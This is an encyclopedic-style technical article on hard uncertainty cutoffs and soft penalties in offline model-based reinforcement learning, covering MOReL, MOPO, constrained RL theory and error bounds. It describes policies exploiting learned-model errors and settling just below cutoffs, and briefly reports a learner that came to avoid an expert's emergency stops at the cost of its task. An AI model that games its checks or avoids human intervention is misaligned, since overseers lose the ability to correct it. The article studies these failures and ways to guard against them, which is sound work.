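# Hard uncertainty cutoffs and the policies that settle just below them

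## Soft penalties and hard cutoffs on a learned model's uncertainty

A hard uncertainty cutoff is a safeguard in model-based reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program practises inside a simulation learned from data. The simulation also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. When the estimate exceeds a fixed level, the cutoff forbids the situation or ends the practice run. At or below that level, it does nothing. The main alternative is a soft penalty, which reduces the program's reward in proportion to the uncertainty. Both safeguards entered offline reinforcement learning in 2020 to keep programs from learning to exploit errors in the simulation.

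### Learning to act from old records

Reinforcement learning describes a task by states, actions and rewards. At each step, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next state. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

A reinforcement learning policy normally improves by trial and error in the environment. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must instead produce a good policy from a fixed set of steps recorded from another policy, without collecting any more. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) name healthcare and industrial automation as suitable fields because exploratory actions there need careful oversight.

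One approach is to train a neural network, called the learned dynamics model, on the records to predict the next state and reward from a state and an action. The policy can then train on the model's predictions. Starting from a recorded state, the policy selects an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the process repeats from the predicted state. This sequence of predicted steps is called a rollout, and the learner can generate any number of them.

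A learned model's accuracy depends on the records near the point where it predicts. Where there are few records, it still outputs a next state and a reward, but these can be wrong in either direction. An optimizer makes actions with high predicted returns more frequent, so it reinforces overestimates and steers away from underestimates. This selection creates a bias even when the model has none overall. For example, if ten actions are each worth exactly 1 and the model's estimates scatter evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will have a predicted return of about 1.4 on average and an actual return of 1.

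Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy earns high predicted reward where the model is wrong, but less in reality. Offline learning makes the problem worse because no new data arrive to correct the model's mistakes. When Kidambi and colleagues optimized policies in a learned model without any safeguard, real performance rose at first, but for three of their four simulated robots it fell quickly after a few hundred updates.

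A better model reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which two models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that such a reversal exists in any sufficiently rich set of policies, unless the two models rank all the policies in the same order or one model rates them all equally. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not help. A more accurate model does limit the size of the reversal, but the limit loosens quickly as the horizon grows. If δ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities and rewards run from 0 to 1, a rough bound allows reversals of up to 100δ at a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ at γ = 0.99.

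### Ensemble disagreement

A single prediction doesn't show how much data supports it. The usual remedy is to train several networks on the same records, each with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. Their predictions converge where records are plentiful, because all the networks have to fit the same data, but can differ where records are missing and nothing constrains them. This spread, called ensemble disagreement, is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it. Uncertainty from randomness in the environment itself, which more data would not reduce, is called aleatoric uncertainty.

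Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, show the effect with a learner that chooses between two slot-machine arms but has data on only one. After training, the ensemble members' predictions are close together for the arm in the data and scattered for the other, whose estimated uncertainty is about ten times as large. Ni and colleagues measure disagreement as the standard deviation of the members' average predictions, while Kidambi and colleagues use the largest distance between any two members.

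An ensemble's uncertainty estimate measures how much its networks disagree with one another, not how far they are from the truth. Networks of similar design, trained on the same records, can share a mistake, so disagreement is low while the error is high. A model can also be accurate where its members disagree. Both failures matter for any safeguard built on the estimate. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes penalties on ensemble spread as typical of existing methods, and notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often degrade the resulting policies.

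### MOPO: a price on uncertainty

The soft penalty comes from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*. They train the policy in the learned model but replace the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where u is the estimated uncertainty at state s and action a, and λ sets the price.

The formula comes from bounding the gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality. At each step, the model sends the policy to a somewhat different distribution of next states than reality would, which adds to the gap according to how much better or worse those states really are. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, no state is worth more than r_max/(1 − γ), so an error in the transition probabilities can distort the value of the next step by at most that amount times the size of the error. If u is never smaller than the true error, setting λ = γ·r_max/(1 − γ) subtracts at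 least as much as the model could have overstated, so the penalized return never exceeds the real one. Training on the penalized return therefore raises a lower bound on real performance.

With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, this λ is 99, and an error of a single percentage point costs 0.99, almost a whole step's maximum reward. In practice Yu and colleagues tune λ by hand, because nobody can supply a u that provably bounds the error. Each of their networks predicts a spread as well as an average, and they set u to the largest spread that any member predicts. The procedure then runs as follows:

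1. Train the ensemble on the dataset.
2. Pick a recorded state and roll the policy forward a few steps, drawing a random ensemble member at each step.
3. Subtract λu from each predicted reward and store the step.
4. Update the policy on a mixture of stored and recorded steps, and repeat.

Predicted spread and ensemble disagreement are different measures of uncertainty, but later accounts often confuse them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style penalties as disagreement, whereas Ni and colleagues class the original MOPO penalty as aleatoric. Yu and colleagues also tried a version based on disagreement, which did about as well on standard tasks but worse on two tasks that required behaviour outside the data.

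### MOReL: a wall around the known region

Kidambi and colleagues divide all state-action pairs into known and unknown. In the ideal version a pair is known if the model's transition probabilities there are guaranteed to lie within a small distance α of the true ones. No such guarantee is available for a neural network, so the working version uses disagreement. With f₁, f₂ and so on for the members' predictions, it computes

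disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

and marks the pair unknown if disc(s, a) exceeds a threshold.

They then alter the simulated task. An unknown pair always leads to an extra state named HALT, which has no exit and gives a reward of −κ at every step. Known pairs keep the model's predicted transitions and their ordinary reward, without a penalty. The value of arriving in HALT is therefore −κ/(1 − γ). If κ equals the largest possible reward, that is the worst total any policy could receive. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the altered task cannot much exceed its real value if the model is as accurate on known pairs as the ideal definition requires.

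The code is a little simpler. It stops the rollout at the first unknown pair and assigns one large negative reward, equal to the lowest reward in the dataset minus 30, 50, 100 or 200. To set the threshold for unknown pairs, Kidambi and colleagues compute the disagreement among their four networks on every recorded pair, take the mean, and add β standard deviations. They tune β within limits that keep the threshold between the mean and the highest disagreement on any recorded pair.

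Algorithms from around 2000, such as E³ and R-MAX, had already split the world into known and unknown, but they did so to send the learner towards the unknown, where it could gather data. An offline learner cannot gather new data, so MOReL gives it an incentive to avoid the unknown.

Yu and colleagues thought their softer penalty might have an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, whereas a hard threshold would end the rollout.

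### Termination and truncation

A rollout can stop by termination or truncation, and the choice affects what the policy learns. Termination treats the last state as final and gives it a fixed value, while truncation treats the stop as an interruption and still counts an estimate of the reward that would have followed. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step forever, with γ = 0.99. If a rollout terminates with a final value of zero, the return from its last step is 1. If it is truncated instead, that return is 1 plus 0.99 times the estimated value of the next state, for a total of 100 if the estimate is accurate.

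*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning environments, uses a racing agent to illustrate the difference between termination and truncation. If the episode terminates after a set number of laps, the agent learns to optimize for exactly that number, whereas if it is truncated there, the agent learns to drive as if the race went on. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had already called it a common mistake to treat an arbitrary time limit as a real ending.

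Termination can change a policy even without an explicit penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could halt a learner with an emergency stop. The experimenters set the additional training reward to zero throughout and treated each stop as a termination. The policy still learned to avoid stops above all else, and its task success rate collapsed. Ending an episode early forfeits all later reward, which acts as a penalty when that reward is positive. When later reward is negative, ending early at value zero becomes attractive, so a cutoff that terminates needs a κ large enough to make HALT worse than continuing.

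Kidambi and colleagues call their rollouts "truncated", but in the sense used here they are terminated, because they end with a large negative reward. Ni and colleagues do truncate their rollouts. They stop a rollout when disagreement passes a chosen quantile of its values on the dataset, apply no penalty, and keep the estimate of future reward.

Some methods combine a soft penalty with a hard cutoff. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply a soft penalty at every step and end the rollout once its accumulated uncertainty grows too large. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise applies a penalty below a threshold and stops the rollout above it.

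| Method | At or below the cutoff | Above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | No cutoff; reward minus λu everywhere | No cutoff |
| Kidambi and colleagues | Ordinary reward | HALT, with reward −κ |
| Ni and colleagues | Ordinary reward | Rollout stops; estimated future reward still counts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward minus λu | Rollout stops; the formal version adds a charge κ |
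| *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* | Penalty of β times uncertainty | Rollout stops; the analysis charges the maximum possible value |

Hard cutoffs are still used, for dynamics models as well as policies. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) ends each practice forecast in the dynamics model's training when uncertainty crosses a threshold specific to the dataset.

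### What stays free below the line

In MOReL's construction, a pair whose disagreement is 99 percent of the threshold receives its full predicted reward, just as a pair that appears in the dataset a thousand times does. Suppose the cutoff is 1.0 and the policy can choose among three actions. Action A has predicted reward 5 and uncertainty 0.2, action B has 6 and 0.95, and action C has 9 and 1.05. The cutoff rules out C, and the policy then chooses B over A because uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison between permitted actions. Under a soft penalty with λ = 5, the three actions score 4, 1.25 and 3.75, so the policy chooses A. With λ = 2, they score 4.6, 4.1 and 6.9, so it chooses C. A high enough predicted reward can always outweigh a soft penalty. It cannot override the cutoff, but the cutoff doesn't penalize B for its higher uncertainty, even though B's extra point of reward may be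 only model error.

A cutoff may relocate exploitation instead of ending it. Ni and colleagues observe that uncertainty estimates tend to rise with prediction error. If so, the largest overstatements the cutoff still allows should lie just below it, and an optimizer that searches for overstatements should drift there.

A policy may not settle just below the cutoff. Actions and predicted transitions are usually somewhat random, so a policy that stays close to the cutoff will sometimes cross it and incur the penalty κ, and a large κ should keep the policy further away. The best predicted rewards may also lie in the middle of the data.

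The suspicion contains three claims. One is that policies settle just below the cutoff, a pattern known as boundary hugging. To test this, one records the estimated uncertainty along a trained policy's rollouts and checks whether the values cluster just under the cutoff. This claim is only about behaviour, since boundary hugging could be harmless if the model happened to be accurate there.

Another claim is that, among permitted states, the model's error is largest near the cutoff. Testing this requires comparing the model's predictions with the true environment or a simulator of it. If the uncertainty estimate is good, the claim is true almost by definition and not very alarming, since the error at the cutoff is roughly what the designer accepted when choosing it. The claim fails if the ensemble's members share a mistake, because the largest permitted error may then be deep inside the known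 region, where disagreement is low, and an optimizer could find it without going near the cutoff.

The most troubling claim is that the uncertainty estimate is least reliable as a measure of actual error near the cutoff. There are two reasons to expect this. First, Ni and colleagues found that disagreement has a long tail in most datasets, so a threshold set high in the range is based on few records. Second, selection favors states whose error is underestimated, just as it favors states whose reward is overestimated. If a state's true error should have put it over the cutoff but its estimate falls slightly short, the policy can still visit it and receive the full overstated reward.

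If policies settle just below the cutoff and the uncertainty estimate is accurate there, a designer can reduce the model's error by lowering the cutoff. But if the estimate fails wherever the optimizer pushes policies up to the cutoff, lowering it may only change where the estimate fails.

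## Mathematics: when the best policy under a limit sits on the limit

Constrained reinforcement learning formalizes boundary hugging. Every step has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit d. If the cost of a step is its estimated uncertainty, d limits the policy's expected total uncertainty. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when every policy that would be best without the limit exceeds it, the best allowed policy has an expected total cost of exactly d. A cutoff like MOReL's applies to each state-action pair separately, so it needs its own condition.

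### The boundary theorem

The theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions. For a policy π, J_r(π) is the expected discounted reward and J_c(π) is the expected discounted cost, which must not exceed the limit d. Fan and colleagues assume that at least one policy stays within the limit, but that every policy with the highest reward when the limit is ignored exceeds it. Under these assumptions, every best policy within the limit has J_c(π) = d.

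The proof describes a policy by how it divides its time. The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The policy's expected reward is the sum of each pair's reward times its share, divided by 1 − γ. Expected cost is calculated the same way. Any blend of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of a policy that picks actions in each state in proportion to the blended shares. Blending 80 percent of one policy's occupancy measure with 20 percent of another's therefore gives a policy whose expected reward and cost are the 80/20 averages of theirs.

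The rest of the proof is a short contradiction:

1. Suppose a best permitted policy π* leaves part of the limit unused, so J_c(π*) < d.
2. Let π_r be a policy with the highest unrestricted reward. By assumption, J_c(π_r) > d.
3. π_r must earn strictly more than π*. If they earned the same, π* would have the highest unrestricted reward and still respect the limit, which the assumptions exclude.
4. Blend the two, giving π_r a share m. For any m above zero, the reward (1 − m)·J_r(π*) + m·J_r(π_r) is higher than J_r(π*).
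5. The blend's cost stays within the limit as long as m ≤ (d − J_c(π*)) / (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π*)), and this bound is positive.
6. So some permitted policy earns more than π*, which contradicts step 1.

For example, suppose the limit is 10 units, a cautious policy uses 6 and earns 50, and the unrestricted optimum uses 26 and earns 80. The optimum uses 20 more units than the cautious policy, which leaves only 4 unused, so m, the optimum's share of a blend of the two, can be at most 4/20, or 0.2. A blend with that share uses exactly 10 units and earns 56.

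The best policy often has to randomize to land exactly on the limit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) cites a classical result that the optimal policy under one average constraint randomizes in at most one state. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) shows that an optimal policy for a remote-estimation problem is either deterministic or a mixture of two deterministic policies.

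The theorem does not apply when the limit is loose enough to allow the unrestricted optimum. With a limit of 30 in the example, that optimum leaves 4 units unused. The theorem also assumes that the learner can choose among all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. A neural network may not be able to represent the best of them. If the learner could choose only between the two policies in the example, and could not blend them, the best permitted one would use 6 units, well below the limit of 10.

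Fan and colleagues also ask how much a policy inside the limit could gain from a small adjustment. If changes that raise cost also tend to raise reward, the policy can gain reward by moving closer to the limit. For example, if a policy is 4 units of cost below the limit and gains 1.5 units of reward per unit of cost, using half of that room would raise its reward by about 3 units. If the changes that raise cost lower reward instead, moving towards the limit makes the policy worse. The paper uses these results to motivate an algorithm that steers policies towards the limit.

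### An average limit is not a cutoff

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, distinguishes limits on expected total cost from limits that every single step must meet. The same number can lead to very different behaviour in the two cases. Suppose a one-step task offers three actions:

| Action | Estimated uncertainty | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1 | 2 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 5 |
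| Bold | 0.8 | 9 |

If average uncertainty may not exceed 0.5, the best policy picks the bold action 40 percent of the time and the middle action otherwise. Its predicted reward is 6.6, and its average uncertainty is exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. But neither action has an uncertainty near 0.5, and the bold action's is far above it.

A cutoff at 0.5 removes the bold action. The best remaining choice is the middle action, with predicted reward 5 and uncertainty 0.3, well below the cutoff. The unrestricted optimum exceeds the limit in both cases, so the boundary theorem's assumption holds, but its conclusion is false for the cutoff.

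Several papers on safe reinforcement learning warn about average limits for this reason. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes that even an optimal policy can satisfy an aggregate limit while individual trajectories break the condition that each state should meet. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about isolated unsafe actions. It converts the total limit into a threshold for each step, based on the remaining budget and the number of steps left.

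Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, study problems where the limit applies at every step, so an excess at one step can't be offset by a lower cost at another. Working backwards from the last step, they keep an action only if its average cost is at or below the threshold and every state it might lead to still has a safe action. Removing the unsafe actions leaves an ordinary reward problem with fewer choices and no budget to use up.

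The backward step can also keep a policy away from the cutoff. An action with acceptable uncertainty may lead to a state where every action exceeds the cutoff. In MOReL, that path ends in HALT one step later, so the policy can do better by turning back earlier.

A limit on an average can still control how often a policy crosses a cutoff. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one over an episode of T + 1 states. Without discounting, if the expected total cost is at or below zero, the expected number of unsafe states is at most δ, and so is the probability of entering any unsafe state. With δ = 0.05, at most 5 percent of episodes include an unsafe state.

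The guarantee works in only one direction. A policy that leaves the safe set in 1 percent of episodes but stays outside for 50 states each time averages 0.5 unsafe states per episode. It breaks the limit of 0.05 even though 99 percent of its episodes are safe.

### The condition for a cutoff

Let f(u) be the highest predicted return, over current and later steps, available at uncertainty u. Under a cutoff c, the policy chooses the u at or below c with the highest f(u). It chooses c only if f(c) is at least as high as f at every lower uncertainty. If f rises smoothly all the way to c, the policy chooses c.

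A higher return beyond the cutoff is not enough to put the best allowed policy at the cutoff. Suppose f peaks at 0.3, falls until 0.6 and then rises to a higher peak at 0.8. A cutoff at 0.5 excludes the higher peak, but the policy stays at 0.3 because moving towards the cutoff would lower its predicted return. The three actions above are a simple version of this case.

Which case applies depends partly on the recorded data. If the data come from a skilled policy, the best predicted returns may lie among well-recorded actions, and the cutoff may never matter. Improving on a mediocre policy usually requires unfamiliar actions, so predicted return is more likely to rise with uncertainty. Model exploitation also makes this more likely if overestimates grow with uncertainty. Even so, f may stop rising before it reaches the designer's cutoff.

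### A worked example

Suppose a policy can choose any uncertainty u from 0 to 1. The model predicts a reward of 10u, but the true reward is 10u − 16u², so the model overestimates by 16u². Without a safeguard, the policy chooses u = 1, where the predicted reward is 10 and the true reward is −6.

Predicted reward is still rising at the cutoff of 0.5, so the policy chooses u = 0.5. The predicted reward there is 5, but the true reward is 1 because the model overestimates it by 4. True reward is highest at u = 0.3125, where it is about 1.56, but nothing in the model's prediction leads the policy to stop there.

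If a penalty of λu² replaces the cutoff, the policy maximizes 10u − λu². At the best point, a small increase in u adds as much reward as penalty, so 10 = 2λu and u = 5/λ. With λ = 10, the best policy has u = 0.5, the same as under the cutoff, and again receives 1.

They stop agreeing as soon as the reward changes. Let the predicted reward be ku and the true reward ku − 16u², and leave both safeguards as they were:

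| k | Penalty 10u²: chosen u | Overestimate | True reward | Cutoff 0.5: chosen u | Overestimate | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 4 | −2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |

When k doubles to 20, the penalty discourages uncertainty but still lets the policy go to u = 1, where the overestimate is 16. The cutoff holds u at 0.5 and the overestimate at 4. It limits the error at each step only as long as an uncertainty of 0.5 means an error of no more than 4.

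In the row for k = 4, the policy under the cutoff goes to the limit for a predicted reward of only 2 and takes on an error of 4, so it would have done better to stay at u = 0. Under the penalty, it stops at u = 0.2 because the small gain doesn't justify more uncertainty.

A penalty of 16u² would match the model's error exactly, so the policy would achieve the best true reward in every row: 0.25, 1.56 and 6.25. No single cutoff could do that, because the best uncertainty changes with k. A cutoff therefore makes sense only if the designer doesn't know how large the error is at each level of uncertainty. A designer who knew could correct the model by subtracting the error, and would need neither safeguard.

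### When a penalty can replace a limit

In the example, λ = 10 works because it equals the rate at which the best predicted reward would rise if the designer loosened the limit on u². This rate is called a Lagrange multiplier. More generally, *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, states that in a convex problem (roughly, one with no separate peaks or valleys to get stuck in), the best choice under the limit is also a best choice under a penalty whose coefficient equals the multiplier.

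The right coefficient λ depends on the scale of the reward. For k = 20, λ has to be 20 to keep the policy at u = 0.5. The cutoff stays at 0.5 at any reward scale because it is in units of uncertainty. Ramirez and colleagues give the same reason for arguing that limits transfer between tasks more easily than coefficients do.

They also show that a suitable coefficient can be hard to find. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent, and tried 20 coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 percent or less, and the six largest raised it to at least 75 percent, although a finer search might have found one that worked. When the coefficient adjusted automatically during training, the average ended at the target for 15 of 20 settings of the adjustment speed.

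Some problems have no suitable coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimizing cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. If the objective becomes cos x + c·sin x, any c below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x exceeds the limit, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, where sin x is 0, well below the limit. At c = 1, both ends are equally good, and x = π/6 is still not a minimum.

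MOPO's penalty, which is proportional to u, can produce the same jump. If the predicted reward is 10u, subtracting λu leaves (10 − λ)u. The policy chooses u = 1 for any λ below 10 and u = 0 for any λ above it, so no proportional penalty reliably keeps u at 0.5. The penalty in the worked example avoids the jump because it grows with the square of u.

A penalty also can't always reproduce the best policy under an average limit. In the task with three actions, a penalty of 8 per unit of uncertainty makes the middle and bold actions equally attractive, at 2.6 each. Below 8 the policy always chooses the bold action, and above 8 it never does. At exactly 8, every mix of the two actions scores the same, so the penalty doesn't single out the mix that chooses the bold action 40 percent of the time.

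In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in a sequential task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. From the middle region it must move to one of the other two, and from there it can either stay or return. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability gives each region a third of the time. No fixed weighting of the three regions singles out this policy, because every policy ties under equal weights and some other policy does better under unequal weights. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the task by continually changing the weights while the agent acts.

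Economists have long studied a similar choice between taxing pollution and capping it. In *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, Weitzman (2018) recounts that the two are equivalent when the regulator knows all the costs and benefits. His 1974 work showed that this equivalence fails under uncertainty. A fixed tax lets the amount of pollution vary, while a fixed cap holds the amount steady and lets the cost of meeting it vary. In his model, the cap is better when the benefit of preventing another unit of pollution changes faster than the cost of preventing it as the amount of pollution changes.

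That comparison favors a cap over a proportional penalty in the worked example, because each extra unit of u adds the same predicted reward but more error than the last. A penalty that grows with the square of u can do better than either, because it is closer to a tax whose rate rises with pollution. Weitzman also notes that a well-chosen combination of a price and limits on quantity can't do worse than either alone, since each is a special case of the combination. Methods that apply a soft penalty below a cutoff also combine a price with a limit.

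For model uncertainty, the choice between a constraint and a penalty is less clear than Ramirez and colleagues' general advice suggests. They recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements, but accept that penalties may suit proxy quantities without a clear threshold. Ensemble disagreement is such a proxy. If the cutoff is 0.5, a disagreement of 0.49 is acceptable and one of 0.51 is unacceptable only because the designer had to put the line somewhere.

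### How random movement softens the edge

The worked example assumes that the policy can choose its uncertainty exactly. Suppose instead that it aims for a level a and lands at a plus a normally distributed deviation with a standard deviation of 0.05. The cutoff is still 0.5, predicted reward is 10u, and crossing costs 100. The policy now maximizes

10a − 100 · Pr(landing above 0.5).

Let z be the distance from the aim to the cutoff, in standard deviations. Moving the aim closer by a small amount h gains 10h in predicted reward and raises the probability of crossing by h·φ(z)/0.05, where φ is the bell curve's height at z. At the best aim the gain and the extra expected loss are equal:

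10 = 100 · φ(z) / 0.05, so φ(z) = 0.005 and z ≈ 2.96.

The policy aims for about 0.35, roughly three standard deviations inside the cutoff, and crosses the cutoff about 1.5 times in 1,000 steps. Before subtracting the loss from crossing, its average true reward is about 1.5, compared with 1 at the cutoff, because 0.35 happens to be near 0.3125, where true reward is highest. With other numbers, aiming inside the cutoff could just as easily reduce true reward.

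Raising the penalty for crossing the cutoff has little effect on the best aim. When the penalty rises from 10 to 1,000, the best aim moves from 2.0 to 3.7 standard deviations inside the cutoff, a shift of less than 0.1 on the uncertainty scale. In MOReL, the total penalty in HALT can be very large. It is 1,000 when κ = 10 and γ = 0.99, but even that keeps the policy only a few standard deviations from the cutoff.

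The amount of randomness matters more. Halving the standard deviation to 0.025 moves the best aim from 0.15 below the cutoff to 0.08 below it, and with no randomness the best aim is the cutoff. Part of the randomness usually comes from how the policy chooses its actions. If training makes those choices more predictable, the policy can move closer to the cutoff without crossing it more often.

A designer can also build in a margin. In *On Disturbance-Aware Minimum-Time Trajectory Planning* (2025), Masoni, Palermo and colleagues plan racing lines for a car subject to random disturbances. They tighten each limit by Φ⁻¹(p)·σ, where p is the required probability of staying within the limit, σ is the estimated standard deviation of the limited quantity, and Φ⁻¹ converts the probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.999 that number is 3.09, so with σ = 0.05 a limit of 0.5 would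 become about 0.345.

Two professional drivers then followed the planned lines in a driving simulator. The line with no margins gave the fastest laps but took the most steering effort. The line with margins at the track edges took the least effort but gave slower laps. A third line, with margins on tire grip instead, took much less steering effort than the first and was only slightly slower. How much a margin reduces performance can therefore depend on which limit it protects.

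*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) describes the same trade-off for learned policies. A smaller margin allows higher rewards but increases the risk of violating the constraint. Its method therefore searches for the smallest margin that satisfies the constraint with the required probability.

Adding a margin tightens the limit but keeps the incentive to approach it, so the optimizer goes to the tightened limit if predicted reward is still rising there. A penalty that starts rising before the limit changes that incentive. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* offers a basic penalty for unsafe states and a version that adds a penalty inside the safe set, which encourages the policy to stay away from the edge.

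### Random thresholds

Randomness in the cutoff itself has a similar effect. Suppose the designer draws a new threshold at every step, uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the policy can't see it. For u in that interval, the probability of exceeding the threshold is (u − 0.4)/0.2. If crossing costs K, the expected loss is

K · (u − 0.4) / 0.2 = 5K · (u − 0.4).

Between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected loss rises linearly by 5K per unit of uncertainty. Below 0.4 there is no penalty, and above 0.6 the expected loss stays at K because the policy always crosses the cutoff.

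This can make a policy settle within the interval. If predicted reward is 12u − 10u², which peaks at u = 0.6, and K is 0.4, the expected loss grows by 2 per unit of uncertainty. The policy settles at u = 0.5, where predicted reward also grows by 2 per unit.

If the penalty K for crossing is large, a policy facing a random threshold still settles at a boundary. With a predicted reward of 10u and K = 100, the expected penalty rises by 500 per unit of u inside the interval, so the policy stops at the lower end, u = 0.4, just as it would at a fixed cutoff there. With K = 1, the expected penalty rises by only 5 per unit, so the policy continues through the interval to u = 1. A random threshold replaces the sudden jump in penalty with a slope, but the designer then has to choose how steep the slope should be, as with any soft penalty.

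The designer also has to keep drawing new thresholds during training, because a threshold drawn only once is a fixed cutoff, and the policy can learn where it is.

*List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses random thresholds, but to make repeated training runs produce the same few policies. When two actions have almost equal value, a tiny estimation error can change which one looks better. The paper's planner goes through the actions in a fixed order and takes the first whose estimated value is within a random tolerance of the best. The tolerance is drawn from a range that is wide compared with the estimation error, so it rarely falls close enough to a true difference in value for the error to change the decision.

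That argument relies on the differences in value being fixed by the task, whatever the tolerance, but an optimized policy's uncertainty depends on the cutoff. A policy trained against a preset threshold can end up right next to it, where a small estimation error is enough to change whether the cutoff permits a state.

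## Mathematics: what a cutoff guarantees when the uncertainty estimate is wrong

A policy just below a cutoff does little harm if the model is accurate everywhere the cutoff permits. Kidambi and colleagues prove a bound for the ideal version of MOReL that covers every policy, including one that spends all its time at the cutoff. But the proof depends on a guarantee of model accuracy that ensemble disagreement can't provide, and an optimizer tends to pick out the states where the uncertainty estimate is wrong.

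### MOReL's theorem

The theorem compares a policy's value in the real environment, J(π, M), with its value in MOReL's altered task, J(π, M̂ₚ), where unknown pairs lead to HALT. Rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and HALT gives −R_max at every step. For every policy π,

J(π, M̂ₚ) ≤ J(π, M) + 2γR_max·α/(1 − γ)² + 2R_max·D(ρ₀, ρ̂₀)/(1 − γ).

Here α is the largest error the model may have on a known pair, measured as total variation distance, the most by which two distributions can differ in the probability of any event. If a robot has a 1 percent chance of falling and the model puts that chance at zero, the distance is at least 0.01. D(ρ₀, ρ̂₀) is the same distance between the true distribution of starting states and the one estimated from the records. It is zero if the designer knows how episodes start, as the examples below assume.

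The proof has two steps. The first replaces the model's predictions on known pairs with the true ones and keeps HALT. No policy can be worth more in this hybrid task than in reality, because nothing is worse than HALT. The second runs the policy in the hybrid and the learned version side by side. From the same pair, the two runs can reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − α, so the probability that they have separated by step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. After that, their rewards differ by at most 2R_max per step. The discounted total is at most

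Σₜ γᵗ · (1 − (1 − α)ᵗ) · 2R_max,

and replacing 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ with the larger αt gives the theorem's middle term.

With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, that term is 19,800α. An error of α = 0.01 gives a bound of 198, while returns range from −100 to 100. A policy with the maximum predicted value of 100 might have a true value of −98. To keep the gap within 10, α has to be at most about 0.0005.

The last simplification raises the figure from about 99.5 to 198. A gap of 99.5 can occur. Suppose the model predicts that a robot will walk forever, earning 1 per step, but each step actually has a 1 percent chance of a fall, after which every reward is −1. The model's error is only 0.01 at each step, yet the predicted value is 100 and the true value is about 0.5.

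The bound is the same in the middle of the data as at the cutoff, because α is the largest error in the known region. Yu and colleagues' derivation of MOPO gives a finer bound on the gap, which depends on the average error over the pairs that the policy visits. With the same numbers, an average error of 0.002 limits the gap to about 40, even if α is 0.01. If the error is largest at the cutoff, boundary hugging raises the average towards α, but the gap still can't exceed the theorem's bound.

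The altered task can also undervalue a policy. The theorem limits this shortfall too, but with an extra term,

2R_max/(1 − γ) · E[γᵀ],

where T is the first step at which the policy takes an unknown pair in the real environment. If T is always 100, the term is about 73. MOReL may therefore reject a good policy because it leaves the known region, but this term never makes a bad policy look good.

### Why disagreement does not supply the guarantee

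With finitely many states, visit counts can guarantee an error of at most α, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Ignoring constants, an α of 0.0005 requires about 1/α², or 4 million, visits to each state-action pair. Each dataset in Kidambi and colleagues' main experiments contains about 1 million steps in total. With continuous states, the same pair rarely occurs twice, so a guarantee also requires an assumption about how well the model generalizes to nearby pairs.

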